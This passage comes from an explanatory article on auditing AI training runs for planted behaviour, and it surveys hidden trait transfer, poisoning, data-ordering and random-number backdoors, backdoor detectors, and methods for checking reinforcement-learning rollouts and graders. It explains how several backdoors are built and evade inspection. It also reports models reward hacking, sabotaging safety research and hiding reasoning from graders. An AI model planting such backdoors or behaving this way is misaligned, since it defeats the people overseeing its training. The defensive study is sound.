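Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer is possible and don't claim to know how often it happens in commercial training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* raises a further doubt, since its title attributes the effect to LoRA. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. But Hu and colleagues got a stronger effect when they instead trained only the embedding matrix, the table of numbers that represents each token, so LoRA seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

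Other attacks also defeat a reader who judges one example at a time. Lamerton and Roger report that *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) found that a backdoor can emerge from training examples that are each harmless. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) reports a poisoning attack that works across different models and survived all 11 defences tried on the data, including having another model paraphrase every example.

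### Searching a whole dataset

If the trait is spread across thousands of examples, the auditor has to analyse them together. Hu and colleagues do this by looking for the instruction that best explains the dataset. Suppose the teacher wrote its responses $y$ to the prompts $x$ while following a hidden instruction $s^*$. For any other instruction $s$, the original model's average loss on the data is

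$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the model's responses under $s$ differ from its responses under $s^*$. It is never negative, and it is zero when $s = s^*$. In theory, then, the hidden instruction gives the lowest loss, and under mild conditions no other instruction does equally well.

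There are too many possible instructions to try them all, so the SALVE method searches for a good one in stages. It first adjusts a set of numbers, used in place of a written instruction, until the model predicts the data well. It then prompts the same model to describe those numbers in words. The description is often vague or generic, so SALVE builds the instruction sentence by sentence and keeps the versions that help the model predict the data best.

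SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. An earlier method that also prompts the model to describe such numbers did so in 7, and the seven other methods tested never did. For one cat dataset, SALVE produced an instruction that described an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

SALVE often worked even when a student trained on the data didn't pick up the trait. Two Llama models, for example, learned almost nothing from their teachers' numbers under the usual training method, but picked up the preference when Hu and colleagues changed the method. A dataset that seems harmless in one training run may therefore have an effect in another. Two parties that repeat a fixed training run avoid some of this uncertainty, but they would have to inspect the data again if they reused it for another model.

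SALVE also worked when the researchers replaced some of the data with unrelated numbers. It began to name the animal at about the same proportion of original data at which the data began to affect students. SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers had given the teacher its trait by changing the teacher's internal activity instead of by an instruction. For almost all of the models, at least one of three runs on the selected pairs of answers gave a strong clue to the trait.

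The datasets were small, with 10,000 examples in the animal tests and 25,000 pairs in the others. A corpus of billions of documents mixes many influences, and a single instruction could easily miss a minor one, so the verifier would do better to search each source separately. SALVE may also fail if no short instruction can express the trait. Dubiński and colleagues couldn't find an instruction that matched what their students had learned about counting letters or predicting the random network. The traits that SALVE did recover were always active, unlike a backdoor, which is active only when triggered.

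Examining a model's internal activity doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared a model's internal responses to data with and without a hidden trait, and found a clear statistical relationship between the trait and the gradients the data produced. But the researchers acknowledge that they probably wouldn't have recognized the signal without knowing the answer beforehand.

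Egan and colleagues try to find the trait without that knowledge. Their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets that the same teacher wrote for different tasks. The auditor fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model on each one and records how the weights change. Each task should change them in its own way, while the teacher's trait should add much the same change every time. If $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change and $S$ is the matrix that describes how the changes vary between datasets, STIFLE estimates the direction of the trait as

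$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta} \rVert}.$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ emphasises directions in which the change hardly varies between datasets. Suppose four datasets move the weights by 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1 in one direction and by 2, 8, 2 and 8 in another. The average change is 1 in the first direction and 5 in the second. The changes in the two directions are uncorrelated, so multiplying by $S^{-1}$ divides each average by the variance in that direction. This gives 100 for the first and 0.56 for the second, so the estimate points almost entirely along the first.

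The auditor then exaggerates the change in that direction and watches how the model behaves. In tests with animal preferences, the model began to mention the animal in answers on unrelated topics. Removing the change suppressed the preference with almost no effect on the model's performance.

STIFLE always produces a direction, even when there is no trait, so Egan and colleagues describe it as a screening tool. It can also miss a trait that affects some datasets much more than others. They consider this mostly harmless, because such a trait wouldn't reliably appear in the student. This reasoning is less reassuring for a backdoor, which an attacker may need to work in only one situation.

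An auditor who suspects a particular trait should also test for similar ones. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teacher models favourite colours, animals and cities, then measured how student models' preferences changed across 30 options in each category. In 678 of 900 cases, another option gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

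Lamerton and Roger saw something similar in a model they trained without examples of when to behave normally. It sometimes favoured other politicians who resembled the intended one, so an auditor who asked only about the wrong politician might still notice something odd. But the models they trained with those examples almost never made this mistake, and a careful attacker would include such examples.

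## Besides the data, what must both parties fix or check?

A trainer may be able to plant a behaviour without adding any bad documents to the data. In the formula for a training step, the data supply only the batches $B_t$. The trainer also chooses the starting weights $w_0$, the order of the batches and everything inside the update $U$, and the finished weights depend on all of these. A verifier that repeats the training with the same choices will reproduce their effects, including any behaviour planted through them.

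| Input | Why the verifier can't leave it to the trainer |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | Numbers that look random can contain a hidden pattern. |
| Random seeds | The trainer can try many seeds and keep the one it likes best. |
| Order of the data | A chosen order can teach a model something that the same data in random order wouldn't. |
| Architecture | A rigged component can react to a trigger whatever the model has learned. |
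| Settings, such as the learning rate | A brief change can make chosen batches count for more. |
| Training code | The program can add examples or edit weights when some condition holds. |
| Libraries | The training code depends on a great deal of other software that could do the same. |
| Compilers | As Thompson showed, clean source code can compile into a program with a backdoor. |
| Chips | A chip can return wrong results in rare cases, and no source code would show it. |
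| Compression and other later steps | These change the weights after the audited training has ended. |

Some of these entries are precautions, but researchers have demonstrated attacks through others. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes backdoors built into a network's standard components, such as its activation functions (the simple functions it applies to intermediate results). The code that defines an architecture is usually short, so a careful reviewer has a fair chance of noticing such a change. The order of the data and the random numbers are harder to judge by reading.

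### Clean data in a chosen order

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) reports that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the order of the training data. An attacker with many ordinary examples can group them into batches that move the weights much as poisoned examples would.

In the experiments, the attacker inserted up to 20 specially ordered batches for every 50,000 ordinary examples over ten passes through the data, then added 80 more such batches at the end. Most models needed only three to five of those 80. In one test, where the attacker used batches of 32 examples and had full access to the model, the backdoor worked about as well as one planted with poisoned data.

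An auditor who read every example would not detect the attack, because every example is genuine. It isn't clear that the attack would work on a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses far larger batches. But shuffling the data at random takes almost no effort, so the parties can do it without settling that question. If the trainer wants to keep certain data for the end of training, the parties can agree on the stages and shuffle the data within each one.

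### Backdoors in the random numbers

Shuffling only helps if the trainer hasn't rigged the shuffle, and rigged random numbers can look ordinary. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, and only the company knows which tiny change to an application, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested, will turn a refusal into an approval.

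They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. They prove three results:

| What the auditor can see | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answers to its questions | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
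| Weights, architecture and training data | Random Fourier feature networks | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Weights, architecture and training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | The planted clique problem is hard |

One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular, many-dimensional grid, and the planted clique problem involves finding a tightly connected group hidden in a random network. Nobody has proved any of these problems hard, but cryptographers have studied the lattice problems closely because newer encryption methods rely on them.

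A trainer can backdoor any classifier by adding a component that checks the input for a valid digital signature and changes the answer when it finds one. A rerun should expose this, because honest training wouldn't produce the component. The trainer would have to disclose it as part of the architecture, where a reviewer could see it.

A rerun doesn't expose the backdoor in a random Fourier feature network. This network classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

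$$\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big).$$

The vectors $g_i$ and numbers $b_i$ are random and stay fixed, so training sets only the weights $w_i$. To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks a secret vector $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, since whole turns make no difference:

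$$\cos\big(2\pi(u + \tfrac{1}{2})\big) = -\cos(2\pi u).$$

For example, if $u = 0.1$, the cosine changes from 0.81 to −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the total does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

Anyone who knew $k$ could immediately check whether the vectors were rigged. Without $k$, telling rigged vectors from honestly generated ones would require solving the lattice problems. The trainer can rig the vectors while using exactly the agreed data and algorithm, and even while publishing its random numbers.

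If the verifier repeats this training with the trainer's random numbers, it gets the same vectors, weights and backdoor, so the hashes match.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with two ordinary Python libraries. Their statistical tests found no evidence of a difference between the backdoored and clean models. But they didn't try to reproduce the hardness proof, and without it, these few tests would be only weak evidence that a better test would also find no difference.

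*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to some deeper networks. The trainer changes only the random numbers in the first layer. That layer must compress the input and stay fixed during training. The tampered and honest models are so similar statistically that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The backdoor lets the trainer change any input in a way that hardly affects the model's output, which could help the trainer get something past a security filter.

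They also point out that, in the 2022 lattice construction, someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better than the trainer's own. The backdoor is therefore hard to detect but gives the trainer no special power.

### What this means for language models

None of these results shows that a trainer can plant a backdoor in a large language model by rigging its starting weights. The proofs rely on random numbers that stay fixed, but pretraining normally adjusts all of a language model's weights over hundreds of thousands of steps. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor in the starting weights could survive further training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) says that their white-box proofs cover only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution.

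An attacker triggers the backdoor in the Fourier network by adding a small vector to the input, and text doesn't allow such fine adjustments. The backdoor also just reverses a yes-or-no answer, which is much simpler than advancing someone's interests across many conversations.

Bogdanov and colleagues mention another construction that does cover language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way of scrambling a program to hide how it works. They consider this far too inefficient for practical use. Even the honest models must contain scrambled circuits, so a verifier could reasonably refuse any model whose architecture includes them.

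The risk from rigged random numbers in language models is therefore unproven, but the parties can easily remove most of it. They could first require the trainer to generate all its random numbers from a short seed with a public algorithm, so that it can't choose them one by one. For a given key $k$, an honestly generated vector has about a 10% chance of landing within 0.05 of a half, so 100 vectors would all do so with a probability of about $10^{-100}$. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the trainer contributes a 32-bit number to the seed, so it can try about 4.3 billion seeds. That is far too few to find such a pattern by luck, but enough to find starting weights with a property that only one seed in a billion gives.

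### Choosing the seed together

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to prevent this kind of tampering. The verifier can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several parties can generate them together. Rivals have good reason to generate them together, since the trainer may also distrust numbers supplied by the verifier.

They can do this with the kind of commitment described earlier. Suppose they need a number from 0 to 99:

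1. The trainer commits to the data, architecture, code and settings, so that it can't adapt them to the result.
2. The trainer secretly picks 37 and the verifier secretly picks 85. Each adds a long random string to its number and publishes the hash of the two together.
3. Once both hashes are public, each party reveals its number and string, and the other checks them against the hash.
4. They add the numbers and keep the last two digits. Since $37 + 85 = 122$, the result is 22.
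5. They use 22 as the seed for a public random-number generator, which sets the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice in training.

Neither party can control the result if the other picks its number at random. Whatever number $a$ the trainer picks, exactly one choice of $b$ by the verifier gives a particular total $t$, so

$$P\big((a + b) \bmod 100 = t\big) = \frac{1}{100}.$$

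The hashes stop either party from waiting to see the other's number before choosing its own. If the trainer wanted the seed to be 22 and knew that the verifier had picked 85, it could choose 37. In practice, the parties would use numbers of about 256 bits, which leave far too many possible seeds for anyone to try in advance.

The party that reveals its number last can still cheat, because it knows the resulting seed before the other does and could claim a technical fault and ask to start again. If one seed in 20 suited the trainer, ten attempts would give it a 40% chance of getting such a seed. The parties should therefore agree beforehand that anyone who refuses to reveal a number fails the audit.

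The trainer could have similar choices during training. If engineers can decide when to return to an earlier checkpoint or skip a batch, they can try several continuations and keep the one they prefer, so the rules for these interventions need to be in the code before the parties choose the seed.

A joint seed can't fix an existing model, because training with a new seed gives different weights. If the trainer chose the original seed alone, the parties can either accept that risk or train a new model together. Training a new model would take about as much compute as rerunning the original training exactly, but the trainer would have to accept that the new model might perform slightly differently from the one it had tested.

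Fixing the random choices also limits what an attacker can hide in the data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors whose triggers follow a secret rule, which lets an attacker keep making new ones. If the rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, the training process has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same process and learn it too. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

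Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The proof doesn't apply if the attacker can rig the random numbers, edit the weights or design the training inputs around the secret. It also assumes the defender already has examples of triggers. Kaneko's result is therefore more relevant to whether the parties could work out a backdoor's rule after an incident than to whether they would notice the backdoor beforehand.

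### Software, chips and compression

Before choosing the seed, the parties should also fix the software:

1. They list every component by version and hash, including libraries, compilers, drivers and the firmware built into the chips.
2. Each party builds the software from source where it can, and they compare the resulting files.
3. Each reviews the source, paying particular attention to code that handles the data, random numbers or weights.
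4. Each runs the training on its own machines, and they compare the hashes of their checkpoints as they go.

Matching files don't rule out a backdoor in a compiler that both parties used, and both parties may lack the source code for the firmware. Repeating the training independently, with a different compiler and chips, helps with either problem. If the trainer's compiler or chips secretly altered the training, the verifier would get different weights, unless its own equipment made the same change. Comparing the checkpoints from the two runs would then show roughly when the change happened.

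This resembles Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, except that his two compilers can translate a program differently. In training, both sets of tools must do the arithmetic exactly the same way, which requires deterministic kernels that give identical results on chips from different manufacturers.

Separate runs are also less independent if the parties buy their chips from the same manufacturer. If an exact run on completely different hardware is too difficult, the parties could repeat a few randomly chosen steps on their own ordinary processors. This spot check could easily miss a chip that interfered only once.

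The parties also have to check anything done to the weights after training. Developers often compress a finished model by rounding its weights so that it takes less memory and runs faster. If a weight is 0.49 in one model and 0.51 in another, rounding to whole numbers makes it 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Two models that behave almost identically before compression can therefore behave differently afterwards.

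The verifier can repeat the compression with a tiny fraction of the computation needed for training and compare the hashes. A match shows that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, but the procedure could bring out a behaviour that was absent before compression. Tests for planted behaviour therefore need to cover the compressed model, which people will use.

### What inspecting the finished weights adds

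Fixing these inputs reduces the trainer's freedom, but the parties may still want to search the finished model for anything they missed. The largest public test of this approach is TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It began in 2020 and gave competing teams large collections of models, some with planted backdoors. The teams had to identify the backdoored models without any control over how the models were trained.

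The tasks included classifying images, finding objects in them, analysing text, playing simple games, and detecting malicious files or network traffic. The programme added large language models near the end. According to Reese and colleagues, two methods emerged: weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights, and trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor.

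The main score, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Task | Method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Text analysis | PICCOLO | About 0.9 |
| Finding objects in images | ODSCAN | 0.95 and 0.93 in two rounds |
| Large language models | BAIT | 1.00 |

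BAIT might miss a secret loyalty, despite its perfect score and its average score of 0.98 in a wider test on 125 models. It relies on the backdoor producing a fixed piece of text. Once a backdoored model has written the first word of that text, it gives unusually high probability to the rest, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT tries possible first words and looks for this pattern. But a model with a secret loyalty might never repeat the same sentence, so there would be no fixed text for BAIT to find.

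Detectors were also less reliable on backdoors that worked less often. The official language-model test included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams' detectors got perfect scores on it, but their results varied widely on a separate set with 12 models whose backdoors worked less often, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and the median drop in score for detectors of backdoors in question-answering models was less than 0.05. Still, an attacker who expects an inspection has a reason to make a backdoor slightly unreliable.

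Weight analysis worked best on small models when the team had similar clean and backdoored models for comparison. A verifier inspecting a single very large model wouldn't have such comparison models. It could train them, but 100 models the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cost about $1.3 billion in pretraining alone, at the prices assumed earlier. Reese and colleagues say the programme didn't fully cover models with more than 7 billion weights, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than 200 times that number. They also list reasoning models, AI agents and cryptographically hidden backdoors as areas for further work.

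Honestly trained models caused false alarms. A classifier trained mostly on pictures of cows in fields may learn to recognize cows by the grass, and someone could exploit this much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural Trojans". A suspicious result is therefore a reason to recheck the data and settings, but it isn't proof that the trainer cheated.

Even when a detector finds a real backdoor, nobody has a reliable way to remove it completely without damaging the model. Further training may not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training no longer changes it. If two parties can repeat the whole run and trace the backdoor to particular data or code, they can instead remove the cause and train the model again.

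## Can the reinforcement learning stage be replayed and inspected?

A verifier can replay reinforcement learning if the trainer has logged every rollout, the weights that produced it and its grade. Checking that the log is true is harder, because the model generated much of its own training data during the run.

In pretraining, each batch $B_t$ comes from files that existed before the run began, so the trainer can commit to them in advance. In reinforcement learning, the batch depends on the weights:

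$$B_t = R(w_t, x_t, \sigma_t, E, G).$$

Here $x_t$ is the set of tasks, $\sigma_t$ the random seeds, $E$ the environment (the files and tools available to the model) and $G$ the grader. A small change in the weights can change the text the model writes, and the next update uses that text. A rounding error early in the run can therefore lead to a different training set as well as different weights.

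### One update

Suppose a model is learning to fix bugs in programs. One update might go like this:

1. The training program picks a task, such as a small program that fails a test.
2. A separate program, the inference engine, loads the current weights and has the model make four attempts. The model writes one token at a time, and can run commands and read the results.
3. The grader runs the tests, giving 1 to an attempt that passes and 0 to one that fails.
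4. The training program compares the four grades. In a common method called GRPO, the advantage of attempt $i$ is
$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$
where $r_i$ is its grade. Grades of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58.
5. The training program moves the weights roughly in the direction $\sum_i A_i \nabla_w \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$, where $\pi(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to attempt $y_i$ at task $x$. This makes the successful attempt more likely and the others less likely.

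To repeat this, a verifier needs a log of:

- the tasks in order, and the exact version of each environment
- everything that the tools returned
- the seed and sampling settings for each rollout
- the grader's version, what it received and the grade it gave
- the hash of the weights that produced each rollout
- the order in which the training program used the rollouts, and any that it threw away.

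The verifier can then split the work into two checks. First, it feeds the logged rollouts and grades to the training program and checks that the same weights come out, as it would with pretraining data. Second, it checks that the model produced the rollouts and the grader produced the grades. Without the second check, the trainer could write a poisoned document, log it as a rollout with a high grade, and still pass because the weights would match.

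### Why it is hard to generate the rollouts again

A verifier can check a rollout by generating it again from the same weights and seed, but if one token differs, everything after it can differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model with 235 billion weights answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and gave 80 different answers. Deterministic kernels can prevent this on fixed hardware, but in reinforcement learning the inference engine needs them as well as the training software.

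The two programs usually do the arithmetic differently. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights, and that the problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports a test on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, using a 16-bit inference engine and 32-bit scoring software. The ratio of the two probabilities differed from 1 by more than 0.05 for 11.5% of the tokens.

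According to *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the inference and training programs may give different results even when they use the same kernels, because inference produces tokens one after another while training processes a whole text at once. Kernels like those from Thinking Machines remove the difference in results, but they take a lot of engineering.

Developers care about the mismatch because it can make training unstable, and most of their remedies don't help an auditor much. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes methods that give less weight to tokens on which the two programs give different results, which can stabilize a run without making it repeatable. Rollout Routing Replay is more useful because it records which experts the model used while generating a text and makes the training software use the same ones. An auditor with this record would avoid one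 of the main ways that a rounding error can grow.

Large runs also don't wait for every rollout to finish before updating the weights. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-weight model that Prime Intellect trained using rollouts from outside contributors' computers around the world. These computers worked at their own pace while central machines updated the model, so some rollouts came from slightly old weights. The training software didn't need a record of which weights had produced each rollout, but a verifier would. If the log contained that record and the order in which the trainer used the rollouts, the verifier wouldn't have to recreate the timing of the original run.

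Live tools also make training hard to replay. If the model searched the web in March, the same search in June may return different results. The verifier can feed the recorded results back to the model, but may have no way to confirm that a website returned them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) said that the responsible approach was to train frontier models without live internet access. The aim was to contain the models after the Hugging Face incident, but this restriction should also make runs easier to replay, since a verifier can copy a closed environment.

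A verifier can't replay the human raters' judgments, but it can keep the original ratings and repeat everything the trainer did with them, including training a reward model, which learns to predict what raters prefer. It can also ask new people to rate a sample, but honest raters disagree, so a small amount of tampering is hard to detect. Suppose two honest raters agree on 75% of pairs of answers and someone has reversed 1% of the original ratings. The new raters would then agree with the original ratings on 74.5% of pairs. Even if the verifier knew the honest rate exactly, it would need about 30,000 new ratings for that difference to reach two standard errors.

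### Checking rollouts without generating them again

A verifier can check a finished rollout faster than the trainer produced it. The trainer has to generate tokens one at a time, but the verifier can run the whole text through the model in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues say this often processes tokens three to five times as fast, while Jaghouar and colleagues report up to 100 times for their own system.

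Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, use this pass to check which model processed a text. Just before predicting a token, a language model computes a long list of numbers called the final hidden state. TOPLOC works as follows:

1. Every 32 tokens, the computer generating the text takes the 128 largest numbers in the hidden state, along with their positions.
2. It finds a polynomial that passes through these 128 points and saves the coefficients. They take up 256 bytes, and two more bytes hold a number needed to decode them.
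3. The verifier runs the finished text through the claimed model and computes the hidden states itself.
4. It compares its numbers with the saved ones and accepts the text if the differences are small enough.

Ong and colleagues use the largest numbers because rounding affects them least. For 16-bit arithmetic, the check still allows up to 38 of the 128 to differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size. In tests on three models with roughly 8 to 10 billion weights, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, even when the two sides used different GPUs. Karvonen and colleagues report, however, that with a single set of limits for all models, TOPLOC misses smaller changes, such as rounding the weights to save memory.

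Prime Intellect used TOPLOC when training INTELLECT-2 because anyone could contribute a computer, and some contributors might cheat. Recording the hidden states slowed generation by about 1%. Each contributor also hashed the weights it downloaded, and a seed determined its tasks so that it couldn't pick easy ones. The checkers also examined the token probabilities, because a contributor could save money by generating text with a smaller model and then running it through the correct one.

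In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect controlled the updates and checked the contributors. In an audit between states, the party that controls the updates is itself under suspicion, because it might fake a rollout to plant a behaviour.

TOPLOC alone wouldn't stop a dishonest party from submitting text that the model didn't generate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the party can write any text it likes, run it through the genuine model and save the resulting hidden states, which then pass the check perfectly. INTELLECT-2's extra tests would catch some of these texts, but a forger might evade them by choosing words to which the model assigns fairly high probability.

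Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words by using the random seed. Many inference engines choose a token by giving each candidate $i$ a score

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's own score for the token, $g_i$ is random noise from the seed and $T$ is a setting that controls how varied the text is. The engine picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same seed gets the same noise, so it should nearly always pick the same token. If it doesn't, it measures how far the logged token fell short. Suppose its own choice scores 5.31 and the logged token scores 5.30. Rounding could easily explain that, but not a logged token that scores 1.20.

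In experiments with Token-DiFR, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. Token-DiFR almost perfectly detected a model with weights rounded to 4 bits, using 300 tokens of output. A related method that compares hidden states needed only two tokens. Token-DiFR was less effective at detecting a small change in temperature ($T$), from 1.0 to 1.1, on a mixture-of-experts model when the verifier used a different type of GPU.

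The remaining freedom may still matter to a determined trainer. If 2% of the tokens in a 1,000-token rollout each allowed a choice between two words, the trainer could make 20 such choices and so pick from about a million possible texts. All of them would be close to what the model would have written anyway, which limits the damage. But Karvonen and colleagues designed their tests to find a consistent fault across many answers, and it isn't clear how well those tests would detect someone steering a few rollouts.

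A trainer could gain much more freedom by choosing the seeds. It could generate 1,000 honest rollouts for a task, log only the four it liked best, and still pass every check. The seeds should therefore come from the joint seed described earlier, and the code should specify in advance which rollouts the trainer may discard.

### Making generation and training agree exactly

If training and inference produced exactly the same numbers, no tolerance would be needed. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) cites a November 2025 post on "bitwise consistent" reinforcement learning with vLLM, a widely used inference engine, and TorchTitan, a training library. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* aims for the same consistency when the training and inference programs split the model across different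 numbers of GPUs. It argues for changing the kernels because the usual corrections only partly reduce the mismatch. DeepSeek's claim of identical results across training and inference, mentioned earlier, suggests that large developers can do this too.

If both programs agree bit for bit, one fast pass over a finished rollout gives the exact probabilities the model used to generate it. With the seed, the verifier can require every token to match, which closes the gap that Token-DiFR leaves. The log still has to identify the weights, because even identical kernels produce different results if the inference engine is using an older checkpoint.

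Checking every rollout might not cost much. Suppose a run contains ten trillion tokens and the model uses 49 billion weights per token, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does. At the GPU speed and rental price assumed earlier, one pass over all the tokens would cost about $1.4 million, though long rollouts would add to this. TOPLOC's records would take about 81 terabytes. A government that wanted to rely on the model could afford to check every rollout, so it wouldn't have to accept a spot check's weak odds of catching a problem.

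### Did the rollout deserve its grade?

The reward reported for a genuine rollout can be false. In INTELLECT-2, the contributors' computers ran the programs that the model wrote. Jaghouar and colleagues describe a check that the reported rewards fell within set limits, but this check alone would accept a reward of 1 for a program that had failed its tests. Someone has to rerun the tests to detect the false reward.

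The verifier can easily rerun the grader and compare grades when the grader is an ordinary program. When the grader is a model, the verifier needs its weights, prompt and seed, and can check its output in the same way as any other rollout. Either way, a matching grade shows that the agreed grader produced it, but the grade may still be wrong. If the model being trained finds a way to end the test program early so that it reports success, the grader will give the same undeserved 1 every time the verifier reruns it.

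The verifier can look for such loopholes before training, since the tests are ordinary software. The verifier could have a strong AI model try to get high grades without doing the tasks. This would probably find many loopholes, but the model in training makes far more attempts and may find others.

### Rewards that teach the wrong thing

A grader can also teach an unwanted trait while giving sensible grades. Suppose it adds 0.01 to the grade of any correct answer that recommends a particular company's product. If four attempts are all correct and one recommends the product, the grades are 1.01, 1, 1 and 1. The GRPO formula then gives advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, the same as when one attempt succeeded and three failed, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. When the attempts are otherwise equally good, the tiny bonus therefore has as much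 effect as the difference between success and failure.

Someone who read these rollouts would find four good answers. They would see the bias only by comparing many grades or inspecting the grader itself. An auditor can experiment on the grader, which is an advantage it doesn't have with pretraining data. It can take 10,000 rollouts, swap one company's name for another's and grade them again. But it has to think of testing for bias between companies, and Lamerton and Roger's auditors had little success until they knew which politician to ask about.

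People who supply the ratings can also plant a backdoor without the trainer's knowledge. Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that poisoned human feedback could train a model to give harmful answers when a secret word was added to any request.

Rewards can have unintended bad effects. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system earned a reward for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Every successful rollout would have looked fine, because running right did collect the coin. The problem appears only when someone moves the coin, so an auditor has to test the model in situations that the training didn't include.

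In November 2025, Anthropic published a more worrying example, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the researchers hadn't trained it to, including trying to sabotage safety research. The information about cheating made this misbehavior more likely than in an ordinary run.

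Cheating is easier to find if the log includes the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting or answering. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, describes using GPT-4o to look for cheating by a more advanced model on programming tasks. GPT-4o did much better when given the chain of thought than when given only the actions and outputs.

### Checking a claim about graders

This kind of monitoring works only if the model's chain of thought shows what it is really doing. If graders can see the chain of thought and mark down reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out but behave the same way. In September 2026, OpenAI published training guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Under these guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How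 OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Developers have broken this rule by accident, so outsiders have good reason to want proof that a developer follows it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had seen the chains of thought of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought for Claude Mythos. The error had also affected two earlier models and gone unnoticed for a long time, so an honest developer could have made a false statement about its graders.

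OpenAI found its own errors with a system that automatically searches training runs for this problem, so an auditor with the same logs could presumably do so too. But a dishonest trainer might delete the chain of thought from the log of what the grader saw. A stricter check would go like this:

1. The verifier removes the chain of thought from each rollout and runs the agreed grader on the rest.
2. It compares the new grades with the logged ones.
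3. It repeats the weight updates with the logged rollouts and grades, and checks that they produce the trainer's weights.

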